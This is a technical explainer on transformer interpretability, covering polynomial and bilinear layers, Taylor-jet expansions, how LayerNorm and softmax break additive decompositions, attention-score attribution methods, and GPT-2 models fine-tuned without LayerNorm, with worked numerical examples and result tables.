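If x is a sum of several heads' outputs, the x⁴ term contains products of up to four of them. Degrees multiply from layer to layer, so twelve quadratic layers give a polynomial of degree 2^12 = 4,096. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) work with models made entirely of polynomial layers, including attention layers of degree five that have no softmax. For a polynomial of degree n in d inputs, the full coefficient table for one output has (d + 1)^n entries. Two bilinear layers on a stream of 512 entries have degree four, so they would need about 69 billion coefficients per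 output, although many are redundant.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use that table without building it. They compute how similar two such models are by working through the layers one at a time, and the result covers all inputs rather than a sample. In one test, they trained a one-layer image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond on it as the digit 9. Comparing the models' polynomials revealed the change, while comparing their outputs on clean images barely did. But a similarity score doesn't break a model into understandable terms. The largest language model they tested was a two-layer transformer, and they note that the method excludes most leading architectures.

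To test whether polynomial models can compete at a larger size, Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four models of about 500 million parameters on web text and compared how much data each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The fully polynomial model needed about 4% more data than the ordinary one. Almost all of the extra data was due to replacing softmax attention, since the bilinear MLP did about as well as SwiGLU. Polynomial versions of smaller models did much worse, which Riggs attributes to training settings tuned for softmax. Allowing for this and other caveats, Riggs estimates that the true figure is between 15% worse and 10% better than ordinary attention. A commenter on the post recalled that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had tried to interpret ordinary networks by breaking them into terms of different orders. Riggs answered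 that this would fail on polynomial models too, because the number of terms grows exponentially.

### Taylor series and jets

For ordinary networks, we can approximate each nonlinear function by a polynomial and track the error. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this for whole residual networks with jets, which are truncated Taylor series treated as functions. It replaces a nonlinear function of a sum with a weighted average of Taylor expansions, one centred on each part of the sum. The remainder is the difference between the original function and this average.

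Suppose the function is u² and the stream holds 1 from one path and 2 from another, so the true output is 9. We weight each path by ½. At order zero, we apply the function to each path alone, which gives ½ · 1 + ½ · 4 = 2.5 and leaves a remainder of 6.5. At order one, we take the tangent lines at 1 and 2 and evaluate both at the full input of 3, which gives ½ · 5 + ½ · 8 = 6.5 and leaves a remainder of 2.5. The higher order reduces the remainder, but the term labeled as the first path's now also depends on the second path, because we evaluated it at the sum.

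Applied layer by layer, the method turns a network of L layers into 2^L paths plus a remainder. The equation is exact because Chen and colleagues define the remainder as the difference between the network's output and the sum of the paths. They say the expansion rewrites a network and does not aim to approximate it in any strict sense. In general, raising the order does not make the remainder vanish. One reason is that LayerNorm divides by a vector's length, and the Taylor series of that division, centred on a vector c, converges only for changes shorter than c. When c is a single path's output, the change is the rest of the stream, which is often longer.

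Evaluating an expansion takes more compute as the number of paths grows, and each additional order needs another backward pass per path. A full expansion of a 24-layer model has about 17 million paths, so in practice people select only a few. The expansion weights are also a choice, and different weights give different expansions of the same model.

Chen and colleagues report that the logits from their expansions have a cosine similarity close to 1 with the original logits for several GPT models, averaged over 100 sentences, although the agreement varies between model families. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the logits and one can tune the weights for each input to shrink the remainder. When they removed components that their expansions had linked to particular word patterns, the matching logits fell every time, but for four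 attention heads in the first block of OLMo-7B the drops ranged from 0.157 to 0.0001. A more common way to handle the MLPs is to replace them with transcoders, which adds its own error term.

### What folds out of LayerNorm

Only LayerNorm's division causes cross terms, because the other steps fold into neighbouring matrices. Let M be the matrix Id − (1/d)·11ᵀ, where 1 is the vector of ones and d its length. Multiplying by M subtracts the mean from every entry. With y = Mx, and ignoring the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the LayerNorm scale is σ = ‖y‖/√d, where ‖y‖ is the length of y. LayerNorm is then

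LN(x) = √d · γ ⊙ (y/‖y‖) + β

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the same rewriting to express LayerNorm through RMSNorm. Every component that reads the stream centres it first, so we can apply M in advance to the embedding and to the output matrix of every head and MLP. We can also move the gain γ and the bias β into the linear layer that reads the normalized vector, because W(γ ⊙ z + β) = (W diag(γ))z + Wβ, which leaves only the division by ‖y‖.

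In a model that adds no position vectors to the residual stream, the first attention layer reads only the token embedding, so its LayerNorm scale depends only on the token. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can therefore normalize each embedding vector beforehand and ignore that LayerNorm. From the next layer on, the scale also depends on the outputs of earlier layers.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the remaining step, the division. If one component writes (3, 0) to the stream and another writes (0, 4), their sum is (3, 4), which has length 5 and normalizes to (0.6, 0.8). If we remove the second component, the stream becomes (3, 0), which has length 3 and normalizes to (1, 0). The first coordinate rises from 0.6 to 1.0, although the removed component wrote nothing to it.

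The frozen account divides by 5 in both cases. It correctly splits the original output into (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8), but after the removal it predicts (0.6, 0), leaving the first coordinate unchanged. Measured from an empty stream, which the tiny constant maps to zero, the interaction between the two components is (0.6, 0.8) − (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (−0.4, −0.2). Both coordinates are negative because the output always has length 1, so each component shrinks the other's contribution.

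This is why, as Baroni and colleagues observe, each component affects almost every later one. Even if a later head's matrices map everything an earlier head writes to zero, the earlier head still changes the length of the residual stream vector, and therefore the scale of the later head's inputs. GPT-2 small has 25 LayerNorms, two per layer and one before the unembedding, and the output of a first-layer head affects the scale in 24 of them at the position where it is written. In an MLP, by contrast, two contributions interact only in neurons that read both.

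### The direction with no gradient

For small changes we can replace the division by its derivative. With ŷ for the normalized vector y/‖y‖, the derivative is the matrix

(Id − ŷŷᵀ)/‖y‖

The subtraction removes the part of any change that lies along the stream. Scaling up the stream vector doesn't change the normalized vector, so the derivative in that direction is zero. At (3, 4), the Jacobian has rows (0.128, −0.096) and (−0.096, 0.072), and its product with (3, 4) is (0, 0). Freezing the scale drops the subtraction and leaves only the division by ‖y‖.

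Neither approximation is better in every case. The table starts from (3, 4) each time.

| New vector | True output | Frozen scale | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), the second component removed | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) | (0.98, 0.51) |
| (1.5, 2), the whole vector halved | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (−4, 3), another vector of equal length | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.2, 1.4) |

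The last row is the case that worried the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda about attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with one from another prompt. The replacement may have about the same length as the original but point in quite a different direction. *AtP* (2024) analyses this case by comparing how far the gradient estimate and the frozen estimate are from the true normalized vector.

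A two-dimensional example exaggerates what the gradient loses, because the direction along the stream is one of only two, while real streams have hundreds of dimensions. Dunefsky and Cohan (2023), in *Observable Propagation*, computed the directions in the stream that a model reads for particular tasks, such as choosing between "he" and "she". They computed each direction with the derivative of LayerNorm and again ignoring LayerNorm, and the lowest cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.998. They also prove a bound on the expected angle between the two versions for a randomly chosen direction, which is about 4 degrees in a stream of 768 entries. The size of the gradient, however, is proportional to 1/‖y‖ and so varies with the prompt.

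Let n be a direction that some later matrix reads, and let c be a small change to the stream. By the same formula, c changes the reading by approximately (n·c − (n·ŷ)(ŷ·c))/‖y‖. Freezing keeps only the n·c term, and the term it drops is large only if both n and c overlap with the stream. For a logit, n·ŷ is proportional to the logit, apart from the bias. So freezing is least reliable for tokens that the model already scores strongly and for components that write along the existing stream.

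### "Up to a variable scaling"

Elhage and colleagues set LayerNorm aside because "up to a variable scaling" it can be merged into adjacent weights. They argue that multiplying by a number commutes with every other operation in a path. This is true for any single input, and the rescaled paths add up exactly. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) relies on the same fact when it freezes the scale to estimate each component's contribution to a result.

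LayerNorm is not linear across inputs. The component that wrote (3, 0) contributes 0.6 when (0, 4) is present and 1.0 when it is absent, and no fixed matrix gives both. Calling LayerNorm "linear up to a variable scaling" rules out very little, because even u² is u multiplied by a variable factor, u. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes TensorLens, a method that extends this idea to an entire transformer, including its MLPs and softmax, by writing it as one linear operator that depends on the input. LayerNorm is milder than these cases because only one number varies, and it is the same for all the entries of the vector.

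That shared factor matters least just before the unembedding. If we remove a component and keep the old scale, every predicted logit is off by the same positive factor, apart from the bias, so the ranking of the tokens is right and only the model's confidence is wrong. Earlier in the model, a change of scale can alter what is computed. The ReLU neuron from earlier, with a bias of −1, receives 1.6 from its two heads and outputs 0.6. If a third component writes a vector orthogonal to the stream and three quarters as long, the stream becomes 1.25 times as long. The neuron does not read this vector, but its input falls by 20%, to 1.6/1.25 = 1.28, and its output falls by more than half, to 0.28. The scaling does not commute with the rest of the path because the threshold stays fixed. It would in a bilinear layer without biases, where dividing the input by σ divides the whole output by σ². Riggs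 notes that rescaling the input of such a layer leaves the relative contributions of its weights unchanged.

The algebra does not determine how large these errors are in a trained model, but they can be substantial even at the last LayerNorm. In GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues found that frozen-scale estimates of the heads' direct effects differed from the true values by about half their average size.

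## Attention patterns: products of queries and keys, then softmax

Attention multiplies queries and keys to get scores, then applies softmax to get the attention pattern. Once the LayerNorm scales are frozen, the product is the only nonlinearity in the scores, so they expand into an exact sum, much like the output of a bilinear MLP layer. Softmax breaks this exact expansion, and its weights multiply values that come from the same residual stream as the keys.

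### The score as a sum over pairs

Let W_QK stand for the QK circuit, W_Qᵀ W_K, with the fixed divisor folded into it. The score for attending from position i to position j is

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

This is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in x_i for a fixed x_j and linear in x_j for a fixed x_i. If the query is a sum of N parts q_n and the key is a sum of M parts k_m, multiplying out gives

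s_ij = Σ_n Σ_m q_n · k_m

with N × M terms and no remainder. For example, take vectors of one number each, with a query of 2 + 1 and a key of 3 − 1. The score is 3 × 2 = 6, and the four pair terms are 6, −2, 3 and −1. Removing the 1 from the query deletes the two terms that contain it and leaves 4, which is the correct score for a query of 2 and a key of 2.

Before the softmax, two changes to the query have additive effects on the attention score, as do two changes to the key. A change to the query and a change to the key interact only through the term that multiplies them, regardless of what else the residual stream contains. When a position attends to itself, however, one vector supplies both the query and the key, so two changes to that vector can interact.

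In layer 1 of an attention-only model, queries and keys come from the embeddings alone, so the table W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E lists the score for every pair of tokens. In layer 2 of a model with 12 heads per layer, the residual stream at each position is the sum of 13 parts, the embedding and the outputs of the 12 layer-1 heads, so a score there has 13 × 13 = 169 terms. One term pairs embedding with embedding, as in layer 1, while 12 involve only Q-composition, 12 only K-composition, and 144 both.

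Elhage and colleagues write each term as A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W, where A_q describes how information moves between positions on the way to the query, A_k does the same for the key, and W is a table that compares tokens. A_q and A_k are themselves attention patterns, so the terms are fixed tables only if we freeze the patterns of layer 1. The number of terms also grows quickly with depth. The last attention layer of GPT-2 small reads a stream of 144 parts (the embedding, 132 heads and 11 MLP layers), so each of its scores has 144² = 20,736 pair terms, even before we split any part into paths.

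### What softmax does to the sum

Suppose a head can attend to two positions and the second always has a score of 0. The weight on the first depends on its score as follows, where the slope is the change in weight per unit of score for a small change in score.

| Score of the first position | Weight on it | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

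Suppose two upstream components each add 2 points to a score that starts at 0. Either alone raises the weight by 0.38, but both together raise it by 0.48 rather than 0.76, so their interaction is −0.28. If the score starts at −4, either component alone raises the weight from 0.02 to 0.12 and both together raise it to 0.50, so the interaction is +0.28. The two contributions to the score add exactly in both cases.

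Softmax saturates when one weight is close to 1, and its gradient almost vanishes. With scores of 4 and 0, the slope is 0.018, so a gradient estimate predicts that lowering the 4 to 0 would reduce the larger weight by 0.07. The true drop is 0.48. Gradient methods can therefore rate a component as unimportant because the head already puts nearly all its weight on one position. Saturation also slows learning, which is why *Attention Is All You Need* divides the scores by a constant.

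Each weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. In the earlier example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "keep", "it" and "in" gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If some component raises the score of "in" from 0 to 3, the weights become 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The weight on "keep" falls by almost two thirds although its own score has not changed.

One quantity does stay additive. The logarithm of the ratio of two weights in a row equals the difference of the two scores:

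log(A_ij / A_ik) = s_ij − s_ik

In the example, "keep" has 2.7 times the weight of "it" before and after the change to "in". So we can explain exactly, term by term, why a head gives one position more weight than another, but this doesn't give us the weights themselves, which the head uses. Adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the pattern unchanged, so the absolute size of a score means little. Entries of the expanded QK table are therefore hard to compare across query tokens, and Elhage and colleagues found no clearly right way to normalize them.

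### The pattern multiplies the value

The vector x_j affects the head's output, Σ_j A_ij · W_OV x_j, through both the key, which helps set A_ij, and the value. Suppose the first of our two positions has value 1, the second has value 0, and both scores are 0. The output is then 0.5. If one component raises the first position's score to 2, the output becomes 0.88. If another component instead raises that position's value to 3, the output becomes 1.5. Together they give 2.64. The combined increase exceeds the sum of the separate increases by an interaction of 0.76, which is the change in weight (0.38) times the change in value (2).

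A large attention weight does not always mean a large effect. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads often attend to a default token when nothing in the text matches their query. The value vector at that token is small, so the head writes little to the residual stream. To account for this, Elhage and colleagues' diagrams multiply each attention weight by the length of the corresponding value vector.

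Dividing credit for the output among the query, key and value is a matter of convention, as with any product. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, trace credit backwards from a logit through all three. Some variants of their method give each a fixed third of the credit, while others treat the query as given and follow only the keys. They measure how strongly a component influences a pattern by the standard deviation of its score contributions across positions, which constant shifts don't change. The method finds all three known connections between heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for completing sentences with the right name, and correctly labels each as Q-, K- or V-composition. It also ranks the right name as the most important token in 97 of 100 test sentences. These results are stronger evidence for the connections the method finds than for the amount of credit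 it assigns to each.

### Induction as the test case

Induction heads are the clearest example of what we lose when we freeze an attention pattern. If a text begins "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, a model that has learned to repeat sequences should predict "Sally".

In the simplest version of the mechanism, a layer-1 head attends from each token to the one before it. At "Sally", it writes that the previous token was "Aunt". A layer-2 head then reads this through its key matrix (K-composition). Its query at the second "Aunt" comes from the embedding of "Aunt", so it matches the key at "Sally". The head attends there, and its OV circuit raises the logit of "Sally".

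In the expansion of the score, the whole match is one of the 169 terms, Id ⊗ A^prev ⊗ W, where A^prev is the pattern of the layer-1 head. The table W must give high scores to pairs of identical tokens. Elhage and colleagues tested this with the eigenvalue measure they had used for copying, and found that the eigenvalues of W were mostly positive for every induction head in their two-layer model. The test was not circular, because they had chosen these heads by the size of their K-composition, and a large product of matrices need not have positive eigenvalues. The heads also worked on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics cannot help.

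Now suppose that the match adds 5 points to the score of "Sally", and that the other 13 positions the head can attend to all score 0. The weight on "Sally" is 0.92. If we delete the layer-1 head and recompute the pattern, the weight falls to 1/14, or 0.07, and the model no longer predicts "Sally". If we freeze the pattern instead, the weight stays at 0.92 and the model still predicts "Sally". The layer-1 head affects this prediction only through the pattern, so its measured effect in the frozen model is zero.

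Attribution graphs show the linear effects of features on one another with the attention patterns frozen, so they do not explain why the model attends where it does. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the "Aunt Sally" text, with a strong direct edge from "Sally" features at the "Sally" token to the logit for "Sally". The edge is correct, but it does not explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

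The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. The options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model answers "B". The graph shows an edge from the "B" token to the "B" logit, but not how the model chose that option, because the choice was made entirely in computing where to attend. Kamath and colleagues write that for many prompts this missing information made the earlier graphs useless.

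### Expanding the scores in features

The pair expansion works for any way of writing the stream as a sum. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoder features, so the stream at each position is a sum of active features, each a direction scaled by its strength, plus a bias and an error vector for what the autoencoder failed to reproduce. They linearize any normalization before W_Q and W_K, multiply out the query and key sums, and sort the resulting pair terms, which they call QK attributions, by size. The terms add up exactly to the score, but any term that contains the error vector has no interpretation.

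To decide which heads to explain, one must also know which heads carry each edge of the graph. In graphs built from transcoders, an edge can span many layers, and the number of possible chains of heads between its two ends grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing autoencoder features on the residual stream after every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. The attention part of an edge is then a sum over the heads of one layer. For a source feature with strength a_s and direction v_s, and a target feature with a_t and v_t, head h contributes

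a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ W_OV^h v_s) · A^h

where A^h is the head's weight between the two positions. They call this number the head loading.

The change gives up the linear effects between features that transcoders provide by replacing MLP layers. Autoencoder features only describe the stream between layers, so an edge from one layer to the next has to pass through the original MLP. The edge's strength is a gradient taken through the activation functions. This gradient may be valid only near the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues accepted this limitation because the alternatives they tried, such as using features for attention outputs alongside transcoders, accumulated so much error across layers that error terms dominated the graphs.

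The enriched graph still doesn't cover the softmax step from attention scores to attention weights. The head loading takes the weight A^h as given, and the QK attributions explain only the score before softmax.

### Interventions on the attention scores

For the second "Aunt", the QK attributions of the important heads suggest two overlapping rules: attend to any name, and attend to the name of an aunt or uncle. To test the second rule, Kamath and colleagues scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only where the heads with high loadings (about 3% to 10% of all heads) computed their attention scores. The heads' values stayed the same. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

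They suspect that they had to alter so many heads because later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. Such interactions involve several heads, so expanding one head's score cannot reveal them.

The graph also shows how information about "Aunt" reached "Sally". One group of heads moves it there, and their attention scores come mainly from "first name" features in the query and "title before a name" features in the key. These heads respond to content, whereas a pure previous-token head would need only position. Kamath and colleagues left positional information out of the analysis, although it should matter if a text names several aunts and the head has to find the latest.

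Some attention scores combine several independent feature matches. For example, after a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue", the model completes a later "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". A "Mary" feature in the query pairs with a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and aunt-or-uncle features in the query and key pair with each other. The other two pairings of these features contribute little. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a dramatic oversimplification because other pairs also contribute, including one in which a query bias favors names in general.

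In the multiple-choice case, the responsible heads pair a "correct answer" feature in the key with two parts of the query. One is the bias, which makes these heads attend more to correct answers on any prompt. The other is a feature indicating that the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B and added it to those of A or C, and report that the model's answers confirmed the mechanism. They could trace the feature only part of the way back, to features for 1945 and the end of World War II, because error terms obscured the inputs from other positions.

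In one case, the model makes the comparison that decides its answer in the attention scores. It says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found two sets of heads that attend from the color word back to "banana", though they had expected the model to work out the color first and then compare. Pairing yellow with banana raises the scores of the "concordance" heads and lowers those of the "discordance" heads, and pairing red with banana does the reverse. The heads read similar information from "banana" in both prompts, so a graph with frozen attention patterns shows much the same inputs leading to opposite answers. When they strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries, attention shifted from one set of heads to the other and the answer flipped from yes to no. This is strong evidence that the QK circuit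 can perform part of the reasoning, at least on simple checks of this kind.

### Competition between positions

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains attention scores but not attention patterns. Explaining why a head attended to one position may require explaining why it did not attend to the others. The attributions cover every position and include negative contributions, but finding the important ones takes manual inspection.

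Suppose a head attends to A if A is present and otherwise to B, by giving A a score of 6, B a score of 3 and one other position a score of 0. B's attention weight is 0.05 when A is present and 0.95 when it is absent. The attributions for B's score are identical in the two cases, so they don't reveal the rule. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, a tool for studying heads on wide samples of text, say they don't know how often heads implement such rules. They looked only at single query-key pairs, which cannot reveal a rule of this kind.

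One head that Luger and colleagues studied probably works this way. Each of 185 generated sentences lists five cities and assigns them all to one country, but one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attends more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Luger and colleagues compared the head's query vectors for countries with its key vectors for cities, after subtracting the averages. The mean cosine similarity was −0.47 between a country and its own cities and +0.01 between a country and foreign cities. These similarities suggest that the foreign city gets the most attention because the head lowers the scores of the other four, not because it raises the foreign city's score. An attribution for the attended city alone would therefore miss most of the explanation.

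Attributions remain useful for finding K-composition on ordinary text. The same head once attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". The largest pair term paired an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambian feature in the key. The researchers found that an earlier head had copied Zambian features to "a" from the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

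But explaining single examples does not give a rule for new ones. Another head links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, and the attributions pair the 1 with the digits after it. Testing many different years showed that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that was not visible in the attributions or the patterns.

Another approach is to learn simple units that reconstruct the whole attention pattern, including the competition between positions that softmax creates. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained sparse query and key features in matched pairs, summed the pairs' scores and applied softmax. With one direction on each side of a pair, they could not reproduce the original patterns faithfully using a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding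 more features did not reduce the error. They suspect that the one-direction limit caused the failure and have moved to pairs with several directions, though problems in the training setup could also explain it.

### Low-dimensional signals

Another approach looks for directions in the QK circuit itself, with no trained features. The singular value decomposition writes W_QK as a sum over pairs of directions, u_k for the query and v_k for the key, each with a strength σ_k. The score becomes

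s_ij = Σ_k σ_k (x_i · u_k)(v_k · x_j)

This sum has at most as many terms as the head has dimensions, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) uses this sum to find the few directions that make a head attend from one token to another, and the few upstream components that write along them. Without those components' contributions along those directions, the head would not have attended there.

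They needed a linear substitute for softmax to do this. Their summary, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines relative attention as a position's score minus the average score of its competitors. A position with more than an equal share of the weight always has positive relative attention, but a position with positive relative attention can have less than an equal share. With scores of 2, 3 and −8, the first position has a relative attention of 2 − (−2.5) = 4.5 but a weight of only 0.27, below an equal share of one third, because the −8 lowers the average while the 3 takes most of the weight.

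Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, replaced the stand-in with the true softmax. They treat each combination of an upstream component and a singular direction as a candidate signal. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has about 7,500 candidates, whose contributions sum exactly to the whole row of scores. The method ranks the candidates by integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from absent to fully present contributions. In the earlier case of two components adding 2 points each, integrated gradients credit each component with 0.24 of the 0.48 gain in weight, whereas the gradient at the endpoint credits each with 0.035. The method then removes candidates in ranked order, recomputing the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

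Repeating this for each head along the way yields a graph for one prompt. The new graphs are much smaller than those from the linear version. For the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the averages were:

| Model | Nodes, linear version | Nodes, true softmax | Edges, linear version | Edges, true softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
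| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Franco and colleagues conclude that the omitted components were spurious for these attention decisions. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of softmax, because the new version also defines its candidates more finely.

Most signals use one singular direction. The researchers had a language model describe each signal from text that activates it strongly, then tested whether the description could be used to tell such text apart from random text. By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. The test only separates descriptions from noise, so a description can pass without being good.

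The signals reveal differences that a frozen pattern would hide. One of GPT-2 small's name movers copies the right name whether it comes first or second in the sentence. If it comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and the name mover matches on that mark. If it comes first, the match depends on more general cues about sentence structure. The head moves the same information in both cases, and the difference is visible only in the scores.

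The method does not explain why an MLP layer wrote a signal that a head reads, so its graphs stop at the MLPs. The threshold is a rule of thumb. The procedure removes candidates greedily, so the set it finds may not be the smallest sufficient one.

### Contrastive covariances

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) start with a feature they already suspect an attention head matches on. They collect query-key pairs that share the feature and pairs that don't, keeping other properties the same. For each set, they average the matrix q kᵀ, which holds the product of every query entry with every key entry. Subtracting one average from the other leaves the part of the interaction due to the feature, and a singular value decomposition of this difference gives the feature's directions in the query and in the key.

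Lee and colleagues tested the method on small trained heads in which they had planted two features. The method recovered the right number of directions for each feature when the head had enough dimensions for both. When the head had too few, it packed the features into shared dimensions, and the method no longer separated them. Lee and colleagues suggest that softmax makes this packing tolerable because the highest score still gets the most attention even if the other scores are somewhat off.

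They then studied Llama 3.1 8B, where certain heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. One direction was enough for each of five categories. For example, swapping the components of a fruit's key and an animal's key in this five-dimensional space moved attention from one item to the other, far more effectively than swapping their components along five random directions. Some of the attention did not move, so these heads must also match on something else.

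Heads that find which box holds a given object match by the order in which the objects appear, using 2 or 3 directions, and by the object's identity, using 9 or 10. Swapping either component moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it.

Because the scores are linear in the query, Lee and colleagues could split each one into an order part, an identity part and a remainder. In the example they show, some of the score falls in the remainder. The split also shows that the order part gave some score to the wrong box, an error that would be hard to notice in the weights after softmax. Where the order and identity directions overlap, the shared part of the score goes to whichever the researchers subtract first. The method finds only features that someone has thought to test for.

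## What happens when LayerNorm is removed from a trained model

LayerNorm's division by σ lets each component affect almost every later one, but we cannot tell from the algebra how much a trained model relies on this. Baroni and colleagues tested this by replacing σ with a constant in all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, while fine-tuning the models to adapt. The path expansion of the resulting models needs no frozen LayerNorm scales.

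### Replacing the scale with a constant

The simplest way to remove LayerNorm is to replace every σ with its average at once. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, tried this on GPT-2 small. It seemed plausible because σ varies little between ordinary tokens, although it is much larger at the first token and at the marker between documents. The loss (the average of −log p for the correct next token) either became undefined or stayed far above 20, even with further training, whereas guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. But when Heimersheim replaced one LayerNorm at a time and trained briefly after each replacement, the model recovered.

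Baroni, Heimersheim and their colleagues extended this method to the larger models. They replaced each LayerNorm with

FakeLN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ_avg + β

where σ_avg is the average of σ over many tokens, fixed at the moment of replacement. Every step of FakeLN folds into the neighbouring matrices and biases.

They fine-tuned on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. After a short warm-up, they replaced the LayerNorm before the MLP one block at a time, from first to last, training for a few steps after each replacement. They then did the same for the LayerNorms before attention. GPT-2 uses one LayerNorm for the queries, keys and values, but training was more stable when they replaced it for queries and keys first and for values later. They replaced the final LayerNorm last. In GPT-2 small, the replacements ran from step 20 to step 104 of a 300-step run, with about half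 a million tokens per step. The runs used between 0.3% and 1% as much text as the original training.

A constant divisor creates a problem when the vector at one position is much longer than the others, because the next layer then receives a much larger input there. To discourage this, Baroni and colleagues added an auxiliary loss to the training objective:

L_aux = λ · average over positions p of (σ_p − σ̂)²

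Here σ_p is the scale at position p, just before the final unembedding, and σ̂ is the average scale over all positions except the first token and document markers. The penalty pushes the model towards vectors of similar size at every position. An earlier version of the method, which lacked this penalty, broke down on GPT-2 Large and XL. Even with the penalty, some runs failed because the gradients exploded, most often while the researchers were replacing the LayerNorms for the values.

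Fine-tuning changes a model whether or not LayerNorm is present. As a control, Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each model with its LayerNorms intact, using the same number of steps and the same learning rates but no auxiliary loss.

### The cost in loss

The table gives losses on The Pile, a large, mixed collection of text, from which Baroni and colleagues removed sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

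| GPT-2 model | Original | Fine-tuned control | Without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The models without LayerNorm are 0.03 to 0.10 worse than the originals, but fine-tuning on different text accounts for part of this, since the controls are also worse than the originals. Compared with the controls, the models without LayerNorm are worse by about 0.06 for Small and Medium, 0.01 for Large and 0.02 for XL. On OpenWebText, they do better than the originals at every size, but only because they had trained on that text, and they are still 0.01 to 0.07 worse than the controls. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

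Heimersheim estimated that a loss difference of 0.05 is roughly equivalent to shrinking GPT-2 small from 117 million to 93 million parameters. He did not expect the makers of a commercial model to accept a difference that large.

On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a mean loss of 130, against 2.47 for the control. But its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. Three of the 10,000 sequences caused the high mean: a court opinion, a piece of Go code and a C++ file. They contain tokens or token combinations that were absent from the fine-tuning data, such as a tab directly after a line break. Some tokens had losses in the millions. The three sequences, each about a thousand tokens long, must have averaged a loss of more than 400,000 per token to raise the mean that far.

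An ordinary final LayerNorm makes such losses impossible because it scales every vector to the same length before applying its fixed gain and bias, which limits the size of the logits. If the divisor is constant, an unusual input can make the vector, and therefore the logits, grow without limit.

### Direct logit attribution against the true effect

Direct logit attribution estimates what a component adds to a token's score by the direct route to the unembedding. It divides the component's output c by the final LayerNorm scale recorded on the prompt and multiplies the result by W_U. To get the true direct effect, one subtracts c from the final residual vector r and recomputes the final LayerNorm:

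DE(c) = W_U LN(r) − W_U LN(r − c)

In the earlier example, one component writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4). If a token's logit depends only on the first coordinate, the second component's attribution is 0. But removing that component raises the normalized first coordinate from 0.6 to 1, so its direct effect is −0.4.

Baroni and colleagues calculated both quantities for the logit of the correct next token, for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They defined the error as the average absolute difference between the two, divided by the average size of the direct effect. The error was 49% in the original model (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%), 58% in the fine-tuned control (39% to 75%) and 0% in the model without LayerNorm. The first two intervals overlap widely, so fine-tuning may not have made the attributions worse.

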